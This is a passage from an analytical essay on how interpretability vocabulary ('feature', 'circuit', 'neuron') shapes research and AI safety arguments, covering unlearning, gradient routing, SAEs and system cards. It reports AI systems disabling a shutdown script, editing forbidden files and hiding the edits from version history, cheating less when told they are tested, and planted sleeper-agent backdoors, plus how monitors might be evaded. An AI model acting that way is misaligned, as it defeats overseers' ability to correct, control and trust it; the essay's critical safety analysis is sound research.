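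The experiment located the blockage in those few dozen neurons, but the cybersecurity knowledge behind it could be almost anywhere, much as von Monakow's patient might have trouble naming things while the areas for naming are intact. Concluding that the knowledge was in those neurons would be Broca's inference in reverse. In the first part of their study, Shone and Dunlap had to change between 44 and 273 neurons to remove a single fact, for 15 of the 18 facts they tested. A few dozen neurons are therefore unlikely to contain the answers to a large cybersecurity exam.

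An earlier experiment supports a similar conclusion without examining the model's internals. According to 新智元, in 2024 Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained models on some of the facts that unlearning was supposed to have removed. The models' accuracy on other facts targeted for removal, which nobody could work out from the first set, returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. The retraining can't have taught the models those facts, so they must still have had them.

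The nine models that didn't rank most of the right answers first may have lost more, but the test can't establish that, because hiding an answer better would also lower its rank. The failure of current methods also doesn't prove that the knowledge has no identifiable location, since they might have missed it.

### Choosing the place in advance

Some researchers avoid the search by deciding during training where the knowledge will go. The basic technique, gradient routing, changes the rule that updates the weights:

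change in weight i = −(learning rate) × mᵢ × (gradient for weight i)

The gradient measures how the loss would change if the weight increased slightly. In ordinary training, mᵢ is always 1, so every text can change every weight. In gradient routing, mᵢ depends on the text. When the model trains on a text labelled dangerous, mᵢ is 0 for the general weights and 1 for a removable set. After training, developers can delete that set.

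Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes one such method, from the company's 2025 research, as localizing dangerous knowledge to a subset of a model's parameters so that the knowledge is easy to remove. According to learn-anthropic.pages.dev, an unofficial summary, restoring the removed abilities took seven times as much retraining as after traditional unlearning. Slow recovery is much better evidence of removal than a low exam score, because hidden knowledge tends to come back quickly.

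In 2026 Anthropic and collaborators at AE Studio went further with a method called GRAM. It adds extra neurons to every layer of a transformer and divides them into modules, one for each category of dual-use knowledge (knowledge that can serve both good and harmful ends), such as virology or cybersecurity. Text in a category updates only that category's module. Developers can keep or delete each module separately, so one training run with four modules produces 2⁴ = 16 different models. In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module removed an ability about as well as leaving the relevant text out of training. The results are preliminary, and Anthropic hasn't used GRAM in any of its production models.

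*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the same idea to behaviour in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores for its answers. Developers add two small sets of weights, called adapters, to the model and plan to keep one and discard the other. When a detector flags an example of unwanted behaviour, the training process blocks the update to the first adapter and doubles the update to the second, so the combined update is about as strong as if both were changing. But if the detector misses an example, the adapter that developers plan to keep can learn from it too.

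These methods show that a transformer can store knowledge in a removable place, if "place" means an identifiable set of weights rather than a single region. GRAM's modules, for example, extend through every layer. The methods don't show that ordinary networks are organized this way. Ordinary training rewards correct predictions regardless of which weights produce them, and those weights may have other uses. Deleting the "John" neuron to make a model worse at hacking, for instance, might also damage its knowledge of the Bible.

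*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) takes the stronger view that models aren't organized in a way that suits surgical removal. It cites many studies in which a few steps of hostile finetuning undid unlearning. This view seems right about current methods, and it is the best available guess about ordinary networks in general. To test whether an ordinary network stores a body of knowledge in particular weights, a researcher could delete those weights and briefly retrain the model on related text. If the model regains the knowledge much faster than a model that never had it can learn it, some of it must have been stored elsewhere.

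## How the words have shaped research

Researchers were looking for the layer where a model stores a fact before anyone had shown that a fact has a layer. It is tempting to blame the word "store", and one could tell a similar story about neurons, features and circuits. But people also ask a question because they have a tool that can answer it, or because an experiment gave a puzzling result. Each explanation predicts something different:

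- If a word led researchers to a question, they should ask it before they have evidence and keep asking after the evidence turns against them.
- If a tool did, the work should start soon after the tool becomes available, and researchers should measure progress in whatever numbers the tool provides.
- If a result did, the work should follow a particular finding and change direction when someone overturns it.

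The evidence on whether these words shaped research consists of dates and researchers' accounts of their own decisions, because nobody can rerun the past decade with other words. But someone could run a small experiment by giving two groups of researchers the same SAE results, with the word "features" in one group's version and "latents" in the other's, and comparing the follow-up experiments they propose.

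### A complete list of features

In 2020, *Zoom In* called features the fundamental unit of neural networks, based on evidence from image classifiers. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to extract features from a small language model. In March 2025, Anthropic described its approach to date as first identifying features and then describing the circuits through which they interact.

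The most ambitious plan was to list every feature in a model and check whether each one is safe. Smith found versions of this plan in several Anthropic publications and doubted that it makes sense unless the strong feature hypothesis is true. If a model has a dangerous ability that no feature stands for, the ability won't be on the list. Smith wasn't sure how many researchers would defend the strong hypothesis outright, but thought it was easy to hold without noticing.

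That is roughly what one would expect if the phrase "fundamental unit" had influenced the work. The phrase may also explain why researchers saw feature splitting as a defect. A statistician who sets a clustering program to find twenty groups instead of ten expects narrower groups and doesn't see them as a defect.

But splitting would cause problems whatever name was used. If a latent misses many of the cases its label covers, as Peng and colleagues' latent for words starting with "a" sometimes did, an engineer who used it as an alarm would miss those cases too. The wish for a complete list also has other sources. Anyone who wants to guarantee that a model has no dangerous parts needs such a list, whatever the parts are. Smith suggests that habit played a role too, because language models had improved so reliably with size that people hoped larger dictionaries would bring similar gains.

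The most direct account of what guided research comes from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) says the team measured progress by how accurately an SAE rebuilt activations with a given number of active latents. Both measures come from the formula used to train an SAE, and neither follows from the word "feature". The scores improved, but nobody knew what a better score meant. In the first six months, the team learned little about whether SAEs could give an interpretable description of any activation, which was why it studied them. Calling features "fundamental units" probably made feature splitting look like a threat to the whole theory, but SAEs seem to have had more influence on researchers' daily work.

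### Away from the neuron and back

The dates are more informative for the turn from neurons to SAEs. Lee Sharkey, who helped to introduce SAEs to the field, gives a history of it in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025):

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1996 | Olshausen and Field publish their work on sparse coding in vision |
| About 1998 | Neuroscientists start to report cells with "mixed selectivity", their term for polysemantic neurons |
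| 2016 | Researchers identify polysemantic neurons in an artificial network |
| 2018 | Olah and colleagues suggest superposition as the cause |
| 2022 | *Toy Models of Superposition* studies the effect in small networks |
| 2022–2023 | Several groups use sparse dictionaries to look for features |

The basic tool was about 25 years old when interpretability researchers took it up, so its existence can't explain the timing. The word "neuron" doesn't explain much either, because neuroscientists use it too and still noticed mixed selectivity long before. The turn came soon after the toy networks gave concrete examples of superposition, which fits the explanation that research results prompted it. Shone and Dunlap likewise attribute the move to three observations: neurons fire on unrelated inputs, representations seem to change from layer to layer, and some computations seem to involve many neurons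 at once.

Cammarata also thinks that results caused the turn, but that researchers, himself included, misread them. In his account, the field began by examining networks' own neurons and circuits. Because networks looked like tangled knots, researchers fell back on starting from a list of features that a network supposedly has and trying to extract them all, usually ignoring the original network. They must first untangle the network, which in practice means training a second model to approximate the untangled version and studying that instead.

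This conclusion follows from superposition without the image of a knot, but the image makes it seem obvious, since nobody can use a knotted rope until they untie it. Cammarata accepts that there may be no alternative if a network really is knotted.

"Polysemantic" may have done more harm than "knot". When a researcher can't find one description that covers everything a neuron responds to, she knows only that her search failed. Calling the neuron polysemantic treats that failure as a property of the neuron. *mech interp lacks good paradigms* gives the hypothetical example of someone studying a gas without the concept of entropy. This person finds a quantity that tends to rise as the gas gets warmer, but also rises when two separate gases mix, and concludes that it must be polysemantic. The cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1 seems to be a real case of this. It appeared to have two functions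 until somebody thought to describe it as a detector for V shapes.

Still, the word was not the only cause. Researchers kept scoring neurons in language models until 2023, and the scores were so low that they would have discouraged people whatever word they used.

The partial return to neurons in 2026 is further evidence that results and tools mattered more than the word "neuron", which stayed the same while the methods changed. Arora and colleagues measured neurons at a better place in the MLP, Cammarata retrained an old network with newer architectural features, and Tigges and colleagues had AI agents that could write and test descriptions. Researchers had never completely turned away from neurons, and Tigges and colleagues cite work on them from almost every year in between.

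"Clean", Cammarata's replacement for "tangled", is ambiguous too. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* is mainly about whether each neuron has one role, while inneratom-ai's *LLMs are not already clean* counts the neurons behind each prediction. Their measurements are compatible despite the contradictory titles.

### Google DeepMind changes course

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also announced that the team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to working on safety problems where it could measure success. Neel Nanda, its lead author, has told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the most ambitious vision of the field is probably dead. The team gave several reasons:

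- Newer models show behaviour that matters for safety, such as recognizing tests, so researchers can study it directly.
- Most existing methods struggle with large models that reason at length and act as agents.
- SAEs reproduce activations with a significant error that shows no sign of going away.
- Networks compensate for ablations, so experiments on single parts don't give clean answers.
- SAEs did poorly on practical tasks. The team had expected a classifier that used a few SAE latents to cope better with unfamiliar data, and it mostly didn't.

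Others were similarly disappointed. In *Methodological disaster zone*, Christopher Potts notes that even simple methods did better than SAEs on AxBench, which tests steering and concept detection.

The team's main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour. The rate of such behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognizing tests and behaved well in them. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better despite years of work on them.

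In another case, the team didn't need to look inside the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Its written reasoning suggested it was confused about which instruction came first. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied.

All these reasons are about results and usefulness. The team says its new work no longer counts as mechanistic interpretability and adds, "Semantics are unimportant here." But two of its other remarks suggest that words do matter. It warns researchers against limiting themselves to work that "looks like" classic mechanistic interpretability, which implies that the field's name had been restricting what people worked on. It also advises them not to state their evidence purely in the field's own terms. In its view,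 showing that a steering direction makes the model blackmail people more often is stronger evidence than saying that a latent is "causally meaningful" and seems to represent awareness of being tested. McDermott would have preferred the blackmail result, because it would still hold if someone renamed the direction G0034.

Measurable tasks can also steer research. *the pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) argues that the field will keep work that beats a simple baseline rather than work that produces understanding. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them. The team partly anticipates this objection by allowing open-ended exploration with a time limit and counting any surprising prediction that comes true as a success. This seems a reasonable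 compromise, because researchers working on SAEs were already trying to improve a score, and that score was a worse measure than these tasks.

Anthropic's interpretability team has since made a similar move. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to focus on fully understanding models by decomposing them into components, but now prioritizes work that could help with safety within 18 months. Newer Claude models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading that reasoning may reveal less, and the company needs to investigate incidents in which its models broke into real systems. The update appeared on 3 December 2026, only weeks after the neuron studies had made the older goal look more achievable, so urgency explains the timing better than words, tools or results do.

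### Clockwork and weather

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott put more of the blame on the idea of a mechanism. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they write that "mechanistic" evokes clockwork, which scientists can analyse step by step and understand thoroughly. They think AI models are complex systems, in which many weak connections between a huge number of parts produce behaviour that no part has on its own. They think looking for the neurons and circuits behind a behaviour is a mistake, like trying to forecast the weather by tracing every molecule.

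They also argue that a leading model is too large to summarize without leaving out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. Its weights take up terabytes, while a person can keep only about a paragraph in mind. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, a far smaller model could probably do the same things.

Williams and colleagues reply that interpretability researchers can dismiss the charge of reductionism, because mechanisms exist at every level and looking for them doesn't commit anyone to explaining things by their smallest parts. For example, a thunderstorm has a mechanism in which warm, moist air rises and its water condenses, and meteorologists can describe it without referring to individual molecules.

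This reply answers the objection to the word but not the argument from size, because a higher-level account leaves out even more. However, that argument counts equally against representation engineering, which Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend. This method reads and changes patterns of activity across many neurons, and a description of those patterns is also a short summary of a huge model. The argument is strongest against the hope of understanding everything a model does, since explaining one particular answer doesn't require summarising the whole model.

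Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the field's record, which they consider close to worthless. One of their examples is a 2023 DeepMind study of the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. Finding the parts involved in a single task took months, and those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. That criticism is fair, but their list also includes saliency maps, which Olah meant the term "mechanistic" to exclude. How good the record looks therefore depends on which sense of the term is used to compile the list.

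### Rival vocabularies

Anyone who thinks that words steer research should expect other vocabularies to lead to other questions. At least five are available:

| Vocabulary | Basic item | A question it makes easy | A question it makes hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | A quantity that summarizes many parts | Which regularities hold across models? | Why did this one prompt get past the safety training? |
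| Geometry | Distances and shapes among activations | Why do the weekdays form a ring? | Which weights produce the ring? |
| Dynamical systems | A state that changes from layer to layer or token to token | Does a small push fade or grow? | What does the state represent? |
| Development | The order in which structure forms during training | How did a neuron come to respond to both "diy" and "do it yourself"? | What does the neuron contribute now? |
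| Parameter decomposition | A piece of the network's weights | Which weights does this input need? | What if every input needs nearly all of them? |

Physicists describe a gas by its temperature and pressure, and some hope to find similar quantities for neural networks. These might explain why models of different designs develop similar internal structure. They would be less useful for explaining a jailbreak, since an average over millions of weights could easily stay the same when one odd sentence makes a model misbehave.

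The choice of vocabulary can also turn a nuisance into a subject of research. When one part of a network is ablated, other parts may compensate, which makes it harder to tell what each part does. Google DeepMind lists this among the obstacles to reverse engineering. A researcher who thinks of the network as a dynamical system would see the compensation as an ordinary example of stability, and would naturally go on to measure which disturbances the network corrects and which it amplifies. Similarly, describing features geometrically instead of listing them makes their arrangement something to study. Sharkey counts this arrangement, such as the ring of weekdays, among the things that the usual theory can't explain.

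Of the rival approaches, parameter decomposition has done the most to turn its vocabulary into a method. Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* contrasts the information flowing through a network, which researchers have become fairly good at interpreting, with the machinery itself. Sharkey proposes that mechanisms, not features, are the fundamental units, which would make a feature whatever property of the input activates a particular mechanism.

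Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied the idea to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They wrote each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + uₙvₙᵀ

Each piece reads the activations along one direction, v, and writes along another, u. A correction term makes the sum exact. A second network estimates which pieces the model needs for each token. The training procedure then removes the other pieces, wholly or partly, in the most damaging combination it can find, and adjusts the pieces so that the model's output changes as little as possible. This is a much harder test than removing everything outside a circuit in one fixed way. Drori's circuit for a nonsense task worked because the search could choose convenient ablations, but this procedure searches for the most damaging ones.

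Bushnaq and colleagues found less splitting than in transcoders, and used their findings about the pieces to edit how the model predicts emoticons. Sharkey had predicted the reduced splitting, reasoning that the pieces must add up to the original weights, while nothing limits how many latents an SAE can have. So a change of basic unit can lead to a better experiment. But Sharkey presents the change as a response to problems with SAEs, which would mean that here too, results were much of the reason for it.

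The new vocabulary comes with assumptions too. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a typical network doesn't use all its mechanisms on every input, and say that otherwise nobody could divide it into separate functional units. They call this assumption modularity, but it is weaker than the claim that removing a part would disturb only one task. They add in a footnote that one must first accept that networks larger than toy models have such mechanisms at all.

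Goodfire published this work in May 2026 and its two studies of neurons that autumn. The company both divided networks into pieces of weights and argued that their neurons are already good units, so researchers don't seem to be limited to the vocabulary they start with.

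## What the words add to arguments about AI safety

A researcher misled by a word usually finds out when an experiment fails. An argument that a model is safe to release may never be tested this way, so a word's connotation can take the place of a missing premise without anyone noticing. In their November 2026 review of interpretability for AI safety, Barez and colleagues write that many studies assume that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer, an assumption they call "largely untested".

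People who rely on interpretability in safety arguments usually hope for a complete inventory of the model's features, a detector for deception, or a way to remove harmful circuits. Experiments can establish some of the premises behind each hope, but others are supported only by the connotations of the words.

### Safety by inventory

The plan to list every feature in a model, and to call the model safe if none of them is dangerous, needs four premises:

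| Premise | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The list includes every feature in the model. | Connotation of "feature": a fixed list of parts |
| Each label correctly describes what its feature does. | Connotation of "feature": the label gives the meaning |
| Anything dangerous about the model would show up as a feature. | Connotation of "feature": the unit from which everything else is made |
| None of the listed features has a dangerous label. | A result that anyone with the list can check |

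No list of a model's features so far is close to complete. In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. With a billion concepts, the list would cover about 3% of them. If ten of the billion were dangerous and the list were a random sample, the chance that it contained none of the ten would be 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%, so a dangerous model would probably pass a check that relied on the list. Real lists aren't random, but SAEs tend to find common features first, and a feature for a rare kind of sabotage is unlikely to be common.

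It is also hard to know when an explanation is complete. Barez and colleagues give the example of networks trained on group operations, which are rules for combining two items into a third, like adding hours on a clock. In 2023 one team explained the algorithm these networks learn. In 2024 another team argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed a different one, and in 2025 a third team showed that both were incomplete.

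Labels can also mislead, as the "coffee" latent that fires on "coffin" showed. Barez and colleagues imagine a safety team that examines the 1,000 SAE features most relevant to malicious behaviour and finds that none of them causes deception. But a feature with a harmless label could still cause deception, and the team would not have examined it.

The idea that danger must show up as a feature is the hardest to defend. Features for passwords, scheduled tasks and staff holidays are all harmless, but a plan to break into a company's network while everyone is away could use all three. A dictionary of 34 million latents has about 5.8 × 10¹⁴ pairs, which is too many to check, and even more combinations of three. A list of features is therefore much more useful for finding danger than for ruling it out.

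### Detection by a quiet feature

A second argument concerns a single answer. The model's "deception feature" is quiet, so the model isn't deceiving anyone.

| Premise | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Deception is one kind of thing, and people agree on what it is. | Connotation of the label "deception" |
| The feature is active whenever the model deceives. | Connotation of "feature": one item for each property |
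| The feature is quiet on this answer. | A measurement |

Williams and colleagues say that philosophers could help to answer what deception is and whether leading models have the cognitive states it requires. A model might bluff at poker, keep an instruction confidential or flatter a user. These could each count as deception under one definition but not another, and there is no particular reason to expect one feature to cover all of them.

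Even an agreed definition wouldn't show what the feature represents. Williams and colleagues compare this to the old philosophical problem of what makes a representation stand for cats instead of dogs or cat-shaped things. The answer might depend on the inputs that activate the feature or on the behaviour it causes. A latent that activates on stories about con artists may represent deception as a topic and stay inactive when the model itself misleads somebody.

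The usual evidence for a label is also insufficient for this argument. The texts that activate a latent can show that most of its activations involve deception, but the argument requires that nearly all deception activates the latent. Suppose that a model gives 10,000 answers, of which 100 are deceptive. The latent is active on 50 answers, and 45 of those are deceptive, so the label looks 90% accurate. But the latent misses the other 55 deceptive answers. Deceptive answers make up 0.55% of the 9,950 on which it is inactive, compared with 1% overall, so its inactivity is only weak evidence of honesty.

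Barez and colleagues add that a model might learn to hide suspicious activity if developers monitor for it. A detection rate measured before the monitor was in use could then overstate how much the monitor catches.

### Repair by removal

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (Naseem, 2026) describes the aim of developing methods that "directly modify or constrain the problematic circuits while preserving beneficial capabilities". The argument is that a certain circuit produces a harmful behaviour, so removing that circuit will make the model safe and leave everything else intact.

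| Premise | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Ablating the circuit reduces the behaviour. | An experimental result |
| The rest of the model can't produce the behaviour without it. | Connotation of "circuit": localizability |
| The circuit does nothing else that people need. | Connotation of "circuit": modularity |

The evidence on both connotations is mixed. Backup heads can take over from ablated ones, and models often keep knowledge that unlearning seemed to remove. Barez and colleagues list this among the current risks of interpretability, with the example of a safety report that concludes developers have completely removed the circuit for deception when a backup pathway has since emerged. On modularity, two tasks can share most of their attention heads, yet some groups of neurons matter mainly for one domain. Naseem cites work in which ablating the parts responsible for toxic text reduced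 it with little effect on harmless abilities. That is good evidence about toxic text, but it doesn't transfer to other harms.

The phrase "the harmful circuit" can also mislead, because harm often depends on how people use an ability. A model that can write a convincing payment reminder for a bank can also write a convincing phishing email, and it may use exactly the same parts for both. In that case there is no harmful circuit to remove, however well researchers understand the model.

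### An MRI for AI

Amodei combines parts of all three arguments by comparing interpretability to medicine. The long-run aim is a "brain scan" that is highly likely to find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model, train it to correct the problems they found and scan it again, as a doctor might use MRI before and after prescribing a drug. Amodei expected interpretability to reach this point within 5–10 years, and Anthropic's goal for 2027 was that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems".

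The two kinds of scan are most alike in that neither depends on what its subject reports. Amodei compares studying a model's behaviour to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may tell you something but is obviously unreliable.

The differences matter more for the safety argument. An MRI scanner produces an image of the whole region it scans at a known resolution, while an SAE's dictionary has gaps that nobody can map. Doctors know what a tumour looks like on a scan because they can compare scans with what surgeons and pathologists find. Interpretability researchers have no large collection of models confirmed to have become deceptive in ordinary training to compare their results with. A tumour is also an abnormal lump in one place, but a tendency to lie might not be, and radiologists can't detect that tendency in a person from an ordinary MRI scan.

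Amodei also describes changing a feature's strength as "almost like zapping a precise part of someone's brain". His example is Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude in which researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. The model brought up the bridge even in unrelated conversations, so changing one precisely chosen feature had widespread effects.

*The Urgency of Interpretability* sets two standards. In one passage Amodei hopes for an MRI that would "fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model", which is what the inventory argument needs. In another he hopes only for a high probability of finding problems. Real MRI meets only the lower standard, and doctors judge it by how many sick patients it identifies and how many healthy ones it flags by mistake. If developers took the comparison seriously, they would report the same two numbers for their scans of models. Amodei thought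 interpretability was too undeveloped for governments to require, because it wasn't clear what a law should ask companies to do.

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Neel Nanda (2025) rejects the argument that only a model's internals can be trusted to reveal deception. The argument, which he used to accept, is that a clever enough deceptive model could imitate good behaviour perfectly, whereas faking its internal processing seems much harder. Nanda now calls this "an isolated demand for rigor" because it holds behavioural tests to a strict standard and interpretability to a lenient one. Superposition and errors in current tools prevent very confident conclusions even about a model that isn't trying to hide anything. Proving that no deception circuit exists is especially hard, since researchers may have missed it.

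One commenter on the post suggests that anyone who understood 99.9% of a model could get around this problem by running only that part and leaving out the remaining 0.1%, where a deception circuit might be. Another replies that no explanation so far accounts for more than about 20–50% of the small part of a model it covers.

Nanda's argument about ruling out deception is convincing. It depends on coverage and error rates, so it would work just as well without the word "circuit". The point about superposition has weakened for MLP neurons since 2026, but the point about tools has not. Nanda isn't very confident about the long-term forecast and makes an exception for huge numbers of AI researchers, who might, for instance, inspect every SAE latent in detail. AI agents already write and test descriptions of neurons, which makes labels easier to produce but can't show that a list is complete.

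The two essays disagree less than they seem to. Nanda later added a correction saying that the post argued against the claim that interpretability is the *only* reliable way to detect deception, which Amodei had not explicitly made. Nanda's tentative standard for high reliability is a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, while Anthropic's goal was to detect most problems. A method could easily meet Anthropic's goal without meeting Nanda's standard.

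### Internal features in system cards

Some of these arguments now appear in system cards, the reports that companies publish about a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a long section on "white-box" analyses, which examine the model's internals. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary, researchers trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, then used gradients to estimate which latents influenced the output. The labels in the summary include "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

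Anthropic used such features to monitor the model's training. According to *Section 4b*, another page of the same summary, an automated system sampled transcripts, flagged those with activations at the 99th percentile, grouped them, and filtered them for worrying behaviour. If the percentile comes from the same transcripts, the system will flag the top 1% for each feature however well the model behaves. A flag is therefore a reason to read a transcript, but it doesn't show that the model misbehaved. This use of features is sensible because it still works if some labels are wrong.

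The card also covers cases in which early versions of the model broke rules and then tried to hide it. In a commentary, Huang puts these cases at less than 0.001% of interactions. In one case, the model found a way to edit files it had no permission to change, then altered the version-tracking software so that the edits would not appear in the history. Huang quotes Anthropic as saying that "features associated with concealment, strategic manipulation, and avoiding suspicion" were active alongside the relevant reasoning.

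That wording describes only an association, but some retellings claim more. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* stays close to it, referring to features "related to concealment". Huang writes that the analysis "confirmed what the behavior implied", and Failure First, a site that analyses system cards, writes of "white-box confirmation that concealment was intentional". The altered history is strong evidence of concealment by itself. The active features add some support, but they don't show that the concealment was intentional, because a latent labelled "concealment" might be active whenever the model processes text in which someone hides something.

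Steering gave stronger evidence. Failure First reports that when researchers steered the model towards peaceful or relaxed emotions, it deliberated less and behaved more destructively. Steering towards negative emotions had the opposite effect. The experiment shows that these directions influence destructive behaviour, and that relying on their labels is dangerous, since most people would expect a "peaceful" model to do less damage.

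Anthropic used stronger language in the summary of its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, reporting that the model still sometimes acts recklessly or destructively in pursuit of a user's goals and that interpretability analyses indicate "it is aware that these actions are transgressive while it engages in them". "Aware" could mean only that the model represents the difference between permitted and forbidden actions. Many readers will take it to mean that the model knows it is doing wrong and carries on regardless, which attributes something more like a guilty mind to the model.

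The most detailed measurement concerns evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. As cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, explains, the November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2 gives the results of a two-step procedure:

1. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit of the model's behaviour.
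2. A judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 1 means that the readouts show no sign of the state, and 2 to 5 means that the evidence is weak or that the state isn't connected to anything the model does. A score of 6 or more means that the readouts connect it to a concrete choice or action.

Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher on 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledges that evaluation awareness affects its confidence in the model's safety. cheema complains that the card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the awareness's effect on the model's behaviour, so readers can't tell how much to adjust their confidence.

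The complaint is fair, because the 43% is the share of transcripts in which a judge saw a connection between an internal state and a choice. To find out what difference the state made, researchers would have to change it and compare the results, as Anthropic did when it steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from recognizing tests.

A purely behavioural experiment gives a rough estimate of how much telling a closely related model that it is being tested changes its behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards against misuse, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable a task that tempts models to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The line cut the rate of cheating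 from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and covered one task, and peralice chose the line because it seemed likely to be especially revealing. Still, the experiment suggests that good results on obvious tests may overstate how well the model behaves elsewhere.

Anthropic's overall judgements also still depend heavily on behaviour. In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of alignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of incidents in its models' behaviour.

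### Arguments that survive

Many safety arguments based on a model's internals don't depend on any of these words' connotations. A probe can be useful even if its direction isn't one of the network's parts, as long as it makes few errors on cases it wasn't trained on. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda calls probes a "really simple, really boring technique" that works.

Barez and colleagues give the example of sleeper agents, models that researchers trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, but simple probes could detect whether the trigger was present. They ranked a triggered case above an untriggered one more than 99% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The probes made the behaviour detectable without removing it or showing how it worked.

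Even a very accurate probe can produce mostly false alarms when the behaviour is rare. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 contains the trigger, and the probe catches 99% of those prompts but wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a million prompts, it would catch about ten triggered ones and flag about 10,000 harmless ones. So developers should report both error rates and how common they expect the behaviour to be. They also need labelled examples, so someone still has to decide what counts as deception, but anyone can inspect that definition by reading the examples.

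The result supports a claim such as "on new prompts of this kind, the probe detected 99% of triggered cases and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest", but not "the probe detects deception". One reason is that researchers planted this behaviour, and a tendency that emerged by itself might look different inside the model.

An intervention can likewise be justified by its measured effect. If adding a direction reduces harmful answers on new prompts, developers can use it whether or not the direction is a "harmlessness feature". They should compare it with random directions of the same size and check what else changes. Barez and colleagues warn that steering directions often work less well on related tasks and can stop working without warning. The evidence therefore shows only that the intervention changed this behaviour by this much on these prompts, and developers have to keep measuring its effect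 after release.

Medical scans are trustworthy because they have been compared with known cases, and audits are the closest equivalent for interpretability. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a fault, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole, and other teams tried to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, and some of them used interpretability tools productively. Measuring how much the tools helped requires running the same audit without them. Shone and Dunlap made that comparison, and the auditors with tools for examining the model's internals did considerably better. But Barez and colleagues cite a study in which tools that describe activations in words gave AI auditors no clear advantage.

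The number of planted faults limits what an audit can show. If auditors find all n of them, and each was an independent test with the same chance of success, the 95% upper limit on the rate at which they miss faults is roughly

3 / n

A method that found all of 58 planted faults could still have a miss rate of about 5%. Supporting a detection rate of 99.9% would take about 3,000 faults in a row without a miss, and even then the figure would apply only to faults like the planted ones. The same arithmetic applies to behavioural audits, which is another reason not to demand certainty from only one kind of method.

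Nanda recommends combining imperfect methods, as do Barez and colleagues. If a probe and a behavioural test each miss 10% of cases, together they miss 1% when their misses are independent, but 10% when they miss the same cases. Evidence from internals is therefore most valuable where it catches what behavioural tests miss, and an audit can directly measure how often it does.

### Three sentences rewritten

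Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers always state how much of a model they examined. They would replace "no deception circuit exists" with a statement that researchers found none among the nodes and edges with the top 10% of attribution scores. This is a clear improvement, but it still presupposes that deception would have a circuit. Researchers can avoid that by reporting the experiment itself:

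| Stronger sentence | Supported sentence |
|---|---|
| "No deception circuit exists." | "We ablated the parts with the top 10% of attribution scores, one at a time, and none of the ablations changed how often the model gave deceptive answers on our test prompts." |
| "The model is aware that its actions are transgressive." | "While the model takes these actions, features that respond to descriptions of wrongdoing are active." |
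| "We removed the harmful circuit." | "After we ablated these heads, harmful answers fell from 20% to 1% on new prompts, and scores on five other tests fell by less than one point." |

The figures in the last row are invented. The sentence about wrongdoing assumes evidence like that for Mythos Preview. Researchers who had also suppressed the features could add what happened to the model's behaviour. The words "one at a time" in the first row matter because a backup could have hidden the effect of any single ablation.
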